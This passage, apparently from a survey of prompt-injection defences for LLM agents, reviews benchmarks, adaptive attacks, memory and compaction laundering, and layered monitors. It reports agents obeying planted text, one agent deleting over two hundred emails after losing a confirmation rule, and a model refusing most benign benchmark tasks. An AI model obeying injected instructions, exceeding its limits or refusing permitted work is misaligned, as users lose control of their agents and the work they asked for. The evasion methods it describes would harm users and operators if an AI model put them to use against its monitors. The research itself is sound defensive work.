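Untrusted data can still determine which branch of that plan runs. Suppose the orchestrator's program orders a part if a supplier's web page lists it as in stock, and otherwise orders a more expensive one. Whoever controls the page can decide which order goes out but cannot add a third option. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and accept it, though it would violate the stricter property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda programs without endorsement. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL handles branches not taken, so the current software could let through a message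 that depends on untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL avoids CaMeL's other leak because it does not retry failed programs.

### The test on 949 attacked cases

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They paired the user tasks with the attackers' goals to create 949 attacked cases and ran them on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The table also gives the share of the 97 user tasks that each system completed when there was no attack.

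| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
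| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. All of them were boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL blocks by design. But the test used the benchmark's standard attacks, which were not designed to exploit the boundary between agents, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time against separately protected agents. The argument about plans therefore supports multi-CaMeL more strongly than this test does.

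Most of the lost utility comes from CaMeL itself. It fixes its plan in advance, so it cannot add a step when a result makes one necessary, though stronger models are better at planning for this. Moving from separate CaMeL to multi-CaMeL lost Claude Fable 5 a further 1 percentage point and GPT-5.5 a further 7, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than a third of the tasks they could still do. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this extra loss modest, which is fair for Claude Fable 5 and perhaps for GPT-5.5, but not for the other two. Claude Fable 5's totals are low because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, it completed 84.4% under either form of CaMeL and 91.1% without it. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the extra loss from multi-CaMeL averaged 3.2 points.

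Multi-CaMeL does not check whether a trusted message accurately conveys what the user said. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark without any attacker, tests for handoffs that weaken or drop a user's restriction. Its principle is that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but never widen it. If a user says "draft a reply but don't send it" and the orchestrator tells the email agent to "handle the reply", the restriction is lost even though no untrusted data is involved.

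Signing messages between agents is not enough, because an agent misled by an attacker can sign the attacker's text. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that injection success fell from 31.2% to 4.2% in a six-agent system that combined signing with content checks, limited tools and anomaly detection. The tests used a fixed set of attacks on models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current attackers.

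### Notes that lose their source

Agents with long-term memory usually have a model condense each session into short notes. The note "The user lives in Seattle" reads the same whether the user said so or a web page did. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations to test this. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in only one. They tested seven note-writing methods with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, and the remaining combination kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of those claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and left out the other 74.0%, so a memory system can look safe because it omits such claims.

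The researchers then gave models a note without its source and a task that depended on the note. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where it was unauthorised and 49.4% of cases where it was authorised. Naming the source in the note's text only reduced the rate of unauthorised actions to 40.5%. A correct label, stored separately from the text, reduced it to 5.8% and slightly raised the rate of authorised actions. This protection depended on the models heeding the label, and GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions.

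Labels also worked when software produced them. A model picked out the message that supported each note, and the software derived the label from that message's role. In the full system, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, and task success barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, move the check from the model to a monitor. The platform records where each note came from, and a claim in a note gets no more authority than its least trusted source, as in PACT. Payments and other high-risk actions need a confirmation that the platform recorded from the user. Without this defence, attacks on notes written by a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded in up to 93.3% of synthetic cases. With it, no unauthorised high-risk action succeeded, provided the platform's records were intact. *Securing LLM-Agent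 Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also requires a trusted monitor to record each item's origin, and any note derived from untrusted content must inherit that origin.

Labels on files can already last from one session to the next. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for agents, stores each file's label in the file system, outside the model, so a later session that opens the file also gets its label.

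### Permissions that change in memory

An agent's memory can record the source of a permission correctly but get its scope wrong. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example with no attacker. An approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record still lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory treats this entry as permission, and another agent later orders $6,000 of refreshments.

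Across seven memory-writing models, memories contained a false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The acting agent acted on the false permission in 99.0% of trials where one was present, but did so in only one of 390 trials after the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else. The agent was following its records, and a monitor that took its rules from the same memory would make the same mistake.

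The rate of unauthorised actions depended heavily on how the model updated the memory. With structured records, the rate averaged 0.8% when the model wrote the memory from the full history and 27.7% when it revised the old memory after each session. Rebuilding from the full history every three sessions lowered the rate to 4.3%, but the errors could return. In one test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

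A filter that kept only permissions whose cited sources were all entitled to grant them cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who wasn't entitled to grant them, and it kept records that cited the right person but got the scope wrong.

### Summaries in the user's place

When a session grows too long for the model, the software replaces earlier turns with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. Cerruti and colleagues mention a case from February 2026 in which compaction removed an owner's instruction that an email agent confirm before acting, and the agent deleted over two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

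Compaction can also turn untrusted text into a user instruction. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine open-source coding agents and found that this happened 87–100% of the time when the software flattened message roles into plain text, and never when it kept them as separate fields.

Keeping roles separate in the text being summarized does not determine which role the summary gets. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as the latest user message, which is where Progent reads the user's request. The researchers used a version of Progent that writes a new policy for each request because it completed 41 of 60 second tasks, compared with 7 of 60 when the policy stayed fixed after the first request. The summary would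 not affect a fixed policy.

In the clearest test, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from the attacker and gives a different account number. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, and in 59% of cases when a stronger model wrote the policy. The policy written from the user's own words never allowed it.

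Better summaries would not fully solve this. Recent models flagged 219 of the 220 injected instructions that their summaries kept, but they rarely flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that uses the total variation distance again. Let p_L be the chance that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part, then

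p_L − p_A ≤ TV

where TV compares the text in the two cases. A perfect forgery makes it 0, as in the refund example.

Their remedy lets the agent read the summary but gives the policy writer only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows nothing. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked episodes in which the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks when the software presented the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction. The remedy does not help when the user relies on a document for a value, such as the account number.

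CaMeL held up fairly well unchanged because it attaches authority to values. Attacks on it succeeded in 3 of 36 banking episodes after compaction. Since 15 October 2026, the component of OpenAI's Codex that reviews its actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers tampered with a stored summary, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 attack calls and the later version approved none. However, their imitation of the later version's filter accepted old user messages replayed through files the agent could write to. Their authenticated version rejected these messages.

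### Agents without a common hierarchy or owner

The multi-CaMeL argument covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one caller. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to an agent with several callers if each caller starts a fresh session, because a retained history could carry one caller's untrusted data into another's task. They leave open what happens when agents message each other as equals, work in loops or share a workspace. Such a system may have no single user whose request fixes the plan, and no clear point for separating messages from data. Fei and colleagues expect their limit to apply to reports from sub-agents and to memory carried between sessions, but have not measured it in either case.

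When agents have different owners, they also need a way to trust each other's labels. Multi-CaMeL needs every agent to run its interpreter, Xu and colleagues rely on one platform's records, and Fei and colleagues' remedy relies on secret keys that one program holds. Another company's agent could label anything as trusted, and the recipient would have no way to check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes proposals to pass along the whole chain of delegation, narrow the authority at each step, tie it to one task and keep evidence for audits. It calls these a shared intuition among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. None of the experiments above tested agents with different owners, so nobody can yet give an attack success rate for them.

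## Tests against fixed attacks and against attackers who adapt

Most published attack success rates for labels, classifiers and permissions come from AgentDojo or benchmarks built on it. Until late 2025, most of these tests used attacks written before the defence existed. Researchers have since tested defences against attackers who adapt to them, and many classifiers and specially trained models that once looked strong have failed. Monitors have held up better so far, although nobody has attacked them as hard.

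### AgentDojo and its stock attack

Debenedetti and colleagues created AgentDojo's original 629 security cases by pairing each user task with every attacker's goal in the same simulated setting. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports 949 cases in a later version, with the entire increase in the workspace setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Attackers' goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Cases (later version) |
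|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Workspace cases rose from 38% of the total in the old version to 59% in the new one, so the same defence can get a different average on each.

In each case, the attacker's text sits inside data that the agent has to read for the user's task, such as an email or a file. The benchmark's standard attack is one generic message with the attacker's goal filled in. The benchmark checks strictly whether that goal was achieved, so an agent that tries to obey the attacker but gets a detail wrong counts as having resisted. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests another defence, contrasts this check with a looser count that includes calls with wrong or missing arguments.

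An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying it out. AgentDojo tests for this by giving the agent each attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. A small model that Narisetty and colleagues tested could achieve only three of six workspace goals even when asked directly.

In the original 2024 tests, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. The standard attack succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a classifier cut this to 8%. More capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task.

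The figures that made monitors look close to a solution date from 2025 and come from the defences' own developers. As Narisetty and colleagues report them, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded. Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. In a later test by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL with its policies on completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks, even though it was not under attack.

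Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. They intended other researchers to add new attacks to AgentDojo, but many later papers used only the default one.

### What a low score can hide

Some recent models resist the stock attack without any defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate against an undefended GPT-5.5 was 0.0%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.3% for an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original settings. With such models, even a defence that does nothing will show a near-zero attack success rate.

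The model's own score may be misleading too, because a model could learn to recognise widely used attack templates and still obey other attacks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think developers have probably trained many newer models on such templates, including AgentDojo's, so they ran the main tests in *AgentDyn* on older models.

Attacks sometimes fail because the agent takes little or no action. In the tests for *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. But the researchers found in the run records that it often put off financial actions whose details were unclear, so they told it to act without asking for clarification. In the workspace setting, Narisetty and colleagues' small model ignored every attack, apparently because many of the tasks there only ask the agent to read something and answer a question.

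Another problem with fixed tests of classifiers is that the ranking depends on the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on several collections of prompts. The best detector differed between collections, and the results also depended on the score at which a detector raised an alarm. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms might therefore choose a different detector from the one ranked first in a published table.

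### Tasks that need a change of plan

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo also understates how much defences reduce an agent's utility. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A system that fixes its plan in advance can therefore block nearly every attack and still finish most tasks. Outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains instructions the agent ought to follow, so a classifier can delete every instruction it finds with little loss of utility.

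AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, combines 60 user tasks in shopping, software development and daily life with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a request to log in before paying. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDyn also restricts where attackers can write. For example, it puts hostile text in an advertisement on an honest person's website, whereas AgentDojo puts it in the site's main text.

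They tested ten defences against the stock attack. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o. DRIFT, which appears in several of these studies, plans the permitted tool calls in advance. It uses one model to judge departures from the plan and another to strip injected instructions from tool results.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
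| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security score is no more informative than that of a monitor that denies every call. It cannot add steps to its plan partway through, which all of these tasks require. The model that drafts Progent's rules had about 33 tools to choose from, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

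The test put systems that rely on a person's approval at somewhat of a disadvantage. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, and nobody was there to answer, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. A real user could have approved some of the blocked steps. Even so, the drop is large enough to show that the AgentDojo utility figures for CaMeL and Progent do not hold for open-ended work.

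### Twelve defences under sustained attack

The security results from fixed tests held up less well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used large computing budgets and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Some methods trained a model to write attacks, some used a model's gradients to improve them, and another was an automated search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

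| Family | Defence | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Resistance training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |
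| | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting marks outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. On AgentDojo, the stock attack had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time. The reported rate for Meta SecAlign there was 2%. The hidden checks depend on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about it and 95% with full knowledge of it.

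These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of the model. The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no tools. The automated attack on the classifiers used each classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker would often lack. This advantage was probably not decisive, since the human participants had only limited feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the classifiers.

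Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But their study shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test should not be treated as evidence of robustness.

No system in the study tracked provenance labels or enforced permissions on tool calls. Five of its fourteen authors had helped to design CaMeL, but they did not attack it in this study. The twelve broken defences all try either to keep the model from being misled or to detect when it has been, though people often cite the figure as if it covered the whole field.

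### Public competitions

Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario. People also successfully attacked agents built on leading models in two other public competitions.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks made an agent violate its policies. The researchers turned the results into a benchmark whose attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

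*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, which focused on text planted in outside data. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the American and British government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without leaving any sign of it in its final reply to the user.

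Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors.

An attempt counted as successful only if the participant submitted it for judging. Participants submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts, so the overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% success rate also includes many failed experiments, and participants eventually found a successful attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For a company that needs a particular action never to happen, those 13 scenarios matter more than the 0.5% rate.

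Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That holds for the information attackers have but not for their skill, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker would probably do better than average.

The competition tested the defences that developers had trained into the models, including SecAlign 70B's resistance training. It used no provenance labels, no permissions and no monitor between the model and its tools. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that deployed agents need such safeguards, but their results support this only indirectly, by showing that the models alone are not enough.

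The competition also helps explain why fixed tests go out of date. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test made from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong one look invulnerable. CAISI, the American institute, concludes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that evaluations have to keep changing because attackers do. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attack tool, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now use the competition's benchmark in their reports.

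### One automated attacker against both kinds of defence

Competitions are expensive and hard to repeat. AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, replaces the human attackers with a language model and gives every defence the same treatment. It covers ten defences, including CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. (The same lead author also developed ROPE.)

The attacker in AutoDojo is fairly weak. He can place text where the agent will read it and count how many times the attack works, but he doesn't know which defence is present or what the user has asked for. He uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to revise each attack six times. Each version has to work on several user requests that lead the agent to the same text, as a hostile hotel review would reach many travellers.

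That was enough to get more attacks past several of the classifiers. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had stopped every stock attack, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. The success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against the ProtectAI classifier, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that removes suspicious text, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement. Of the five defences that had held the stock attack near zero on this model, Progent was the only one against which revising the attack gained nothing. The revised attacks succeeded against it 7.7% of the time.

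CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models tested. Progent and ROPE reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points. PIGuard and ProtectAI, which delete text the agent needs, cut it by between a quarter and a half.

Ma and colleagues also grouped the user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. A user might give every detail of a payment, ask the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a file, or tell it to do everything on a to-do list it finds online. With no defence, the stock attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the open tasks, which left the choice of action to outside content, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of the tasks in the other two groups. With PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded in 54.2% of the open tasks and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the success rate was no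 higher than 11% in any group. On many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, which blocked the attacker's action and could also block the user's.

These results favour monitors, but the tests used a kind of attack that monitors handle well. The six revisions mostly change the attack's wording, which does not affect a rule about which account may receive money. An attacker who knew the rules would look for a harmful action that they allow.

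Adaptive tests have been limited in scale because each try requires a complete run of the agent, often with several tool calls. *SecPO* (2026), another paper on resistance training, therefore limits its adaptive attacks to 80 of AgentDojo's cases. *AutoPI* attacks all 949 cases on an open model but only 97 on Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Attacks aimed at permissions

Progent's weakest point is probably the language model that drafts its rules, because it reads outside content when it proposes changes. Progent's developers attacked it with GPT-4o as the model and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test independently in 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to draft the rules. In their adaptive attack, they tried to get the rule-drafting model to permit the attacker's action. They took the first eight user tasks in each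 of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every attacker goal, and ran the study three times.

| Setting | Undefended, stock attack | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average against Progent than the stock one. But the evidence is thin. The rates in the workspace setting are all zero, and without it the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. There were also few attacks. In banking, which had 72 cases, the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% is roughly one more success per run.

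Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the figure for adaptive attacks may be low because the attack was weak. Text written to reassure the rule-drafting model may have been less likely to make the agent act. They tried only one adaptive design and did not optimise it. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building products on defences of this type and so has a commercial interest in the result, though they set out these weaknesses at length.

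With Progent in place, average utility under the stock attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many model calls. Part of the drop in utility may be due to a small model drafting poor rules.

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, October 2026) reports a stronger test. It fixes the permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted, which prevents attacks through the rule-drafting model. The paper's system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which start from a noisy passage and refine all of it over many steps instead of writing one token after another. At each step, CoDA removes tool names and argument values that the permissions forbid. If only Alice may receive a report, the model cannot finish a call that sends it to anyone else.

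They compared two ways of writing the permissions. In one, a language model drafted them, and people checked and revised the draft over several rounds. In the other, a model (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5) wrote them once, and nobody checked them. Both methods used the user's request and descriptions of the tools and available rules, but no outside content.

The attack used the search method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with up to 100 tries per scenario. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded steadily more often as the number of tries grew. No attack succeeded against the human-checked permissions in any of AgentDojo's four settings, on either of two diffusion models. With the model-written permissions, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other settings. Both sets of permissions were enforced in the same way, so the difference comes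 from the quality of the rules.

This is the best result so far for permissions under adaptive attack, with two qualifications. First, the attacker could see what the agent did but not its permissions. Cardei and colleagues reply that knowing the permissions would not help an attacker make the agent break them. This is correct if the enforcement works, but it would help the attacker find a harmful action that the permissions allow. Second, few organisations could have people revise the permissions for each request over several rounds, so the 10% for banking is closer to what an automated service might get. Utility under attack held up on Slack and workspace tasks, rose on travel tasks and fell moderately on banking tasks.

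### Tampering with the user's own task

Most of these benchmarks test attacks that give the agent a new task. Permissions are good at stopping those attacks because the new task usually needs a tool or recipient that the user's request does not. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the task already in progress. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims in his evidence that he is owed $1,074.99. An agent that believes him calls the right tool for the right customer but refunds $175 too much.

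Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace, with 1,433 attacks in all, and ran them on five models. In every case, the user's request settles the disputed point or names a record or procedure that does, whereas in the travel refund that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, the agent might have no way to tell a true claim from a false one. Some attacks were direct requests for the wrong outcome, while others misstated a rule or a fact. The table gives the averages for some of the defences.

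| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's text-removing model alone | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT in full | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made almost no difference to security but blocked about a fifth of the legitimate work. In a closer look at two models, Zhang and colleagues found that Progent blocked 8 of 116 harmful calls. Its rules allowed the refund tool because the task needed it, and they could not easily specify the correct amount in advance because it was not in the user's request.

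CaMeL's labels could in principle distinguish the buyer's evidence from the order record, since they come from different sources. Zhang and colleagues labelled the individual fields and wrote suitable policies themselves. Attacks then succeeded only 1.3% of the time, but the agent finished only 13.3% of the tasks. The low attack rate therefore reflects both protection and failure to act, since an agent that never reaches the refund step cannot issue a wrong refund.

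The text-removing model, which works much like a classifier, did better than Progent here, reversing the usual order. It cut the success rate of attacks that openly asked for a different outcome to 2.4%, but attacks that misstated a fact still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap when they rewrote some attacks to get past a different detector, but they did not optimise any against this model. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, its average attack success rate of 6.6% is not good evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

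### Whether monitors are stronger or have been attacked less

Monitors are probably harder to beat when an attack requires a forbidden action. Rewording an email can mislead a classifier, but it doesn't change a fixed rule that reads only the tool call. Experiments support this. In AutoDojo, the same attacker made large gains against several classifiers but none against Progent. The search method that had beaten prompt changes, training to resist attacks, and classifiers more than 90% of the time failed against CoDA's human-checked permissions.

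Monitors have still been tested less heavily than the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked using several methods, large budgets and hundreds of people. The published adaptive tests of monitors consist mainly of a few hand-written attacks on Progent's rule-drafting model, six blind revisions per attack in AutoDojo, and 100 tries per scenario against CoDA. No attacker in the independent tests worked from the actual rules.

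Narisetty and colleagues list attacks that a proper test should include, though they ran none of them. An attacker might forge the source of his text where he can influence the labels, talk the user into approving an action, or extract secrets through a monitor's observable decisions. Each attack targets something the rules depend on rather than the rules themselves, and an attacker who understood the system would probably start there.

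An attacker might not need to go that far, because attacks that stay within the agent's permissions already work. The attacks in the task-tampering benchmark were not adapted to Progent, yet they succeeded almost as often with it as without it. Stricter rules would stop more of them, as CaMeL's did, but so far such rules have also stopped most of the user's work. The advantage monitors have shown therefore holds for actions the user's task never needs, such as sending money when the user asked for a summary. For actions the task does need, existing tests give little reason to trust permissions alone. Tests of label-based systems have mostly used agents that completed too few tasks to settle the question.

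## Experiments that combine the defences

Suppose that two layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on exactly the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

where the last term is how often the second layer misses the attacks that got past the first. Testing each layer separately does not measure this term.

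Layers that work differently can still share failures because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose, for illustration, that two layers both stop every attack in the easier half, and that each independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and 2% get past both (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all attacks. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe more specific causes. The same input may defeat both a model and the model that judges its output if they come from the same family, and two classifiers that cannot process a language will both miss attacks written in it.

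An adaptive attacker looks for these shared failures. The rates above are averages over a set of attacks, but he can choose which attack to send. Once he finds one that reliably beats both layers, he can reuse it, and the 1% average no longer describes his success rate. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, he would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

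### How often checks fail together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on agents' actions fail together. The tests used 1,119 written examples of proposed actions, including 560 that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows two of the pairs of checks.

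| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

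The rules' misses and the judges' misses were close to independent on these examples, but too few actions got past both for Yang to establish independence statistically. On another team's collection of risky commands, the misses of the same kind of pair were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules were also weak outside the subjects they covered. On one set of examples, mostly about cloud systems and software deployment, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.

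A layer's score on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud systems, which cut its misses by a fifth. But a set of three judges already caught every case that the extra rules caught.

Yang tested the checks on written actions, without a running agent or an adaptive attacker. The fixed rules were general patterns for dangerous actions, not permissions written for a particular task. The results support combining different kinds of check, but do not give a miss rate for labels, classifiers and permissions under attack.

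### A monitor, marking and a detector on real models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports a more direct test, which compares several defences and combinations of them on 13 tasks the researchers wrote for an agent with 12 simulated tools. The same check for success is used throughout. It is ordinary code that compares the actions the agent carried out with those the user's request authorised, and it never uses a defence's own verdict.

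The strictest monitor in the study allows only the tools and arguments that the task needs, and applies a simple confidentiality rule to stop private data from leaving. The researchers combined this monitor with marking of outside text and a detector made by prompting the agent's own model to act as a classifier.

The agent ran on two small open models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each defence was tested on 156 attacks and 78 ordinary tasks per model.

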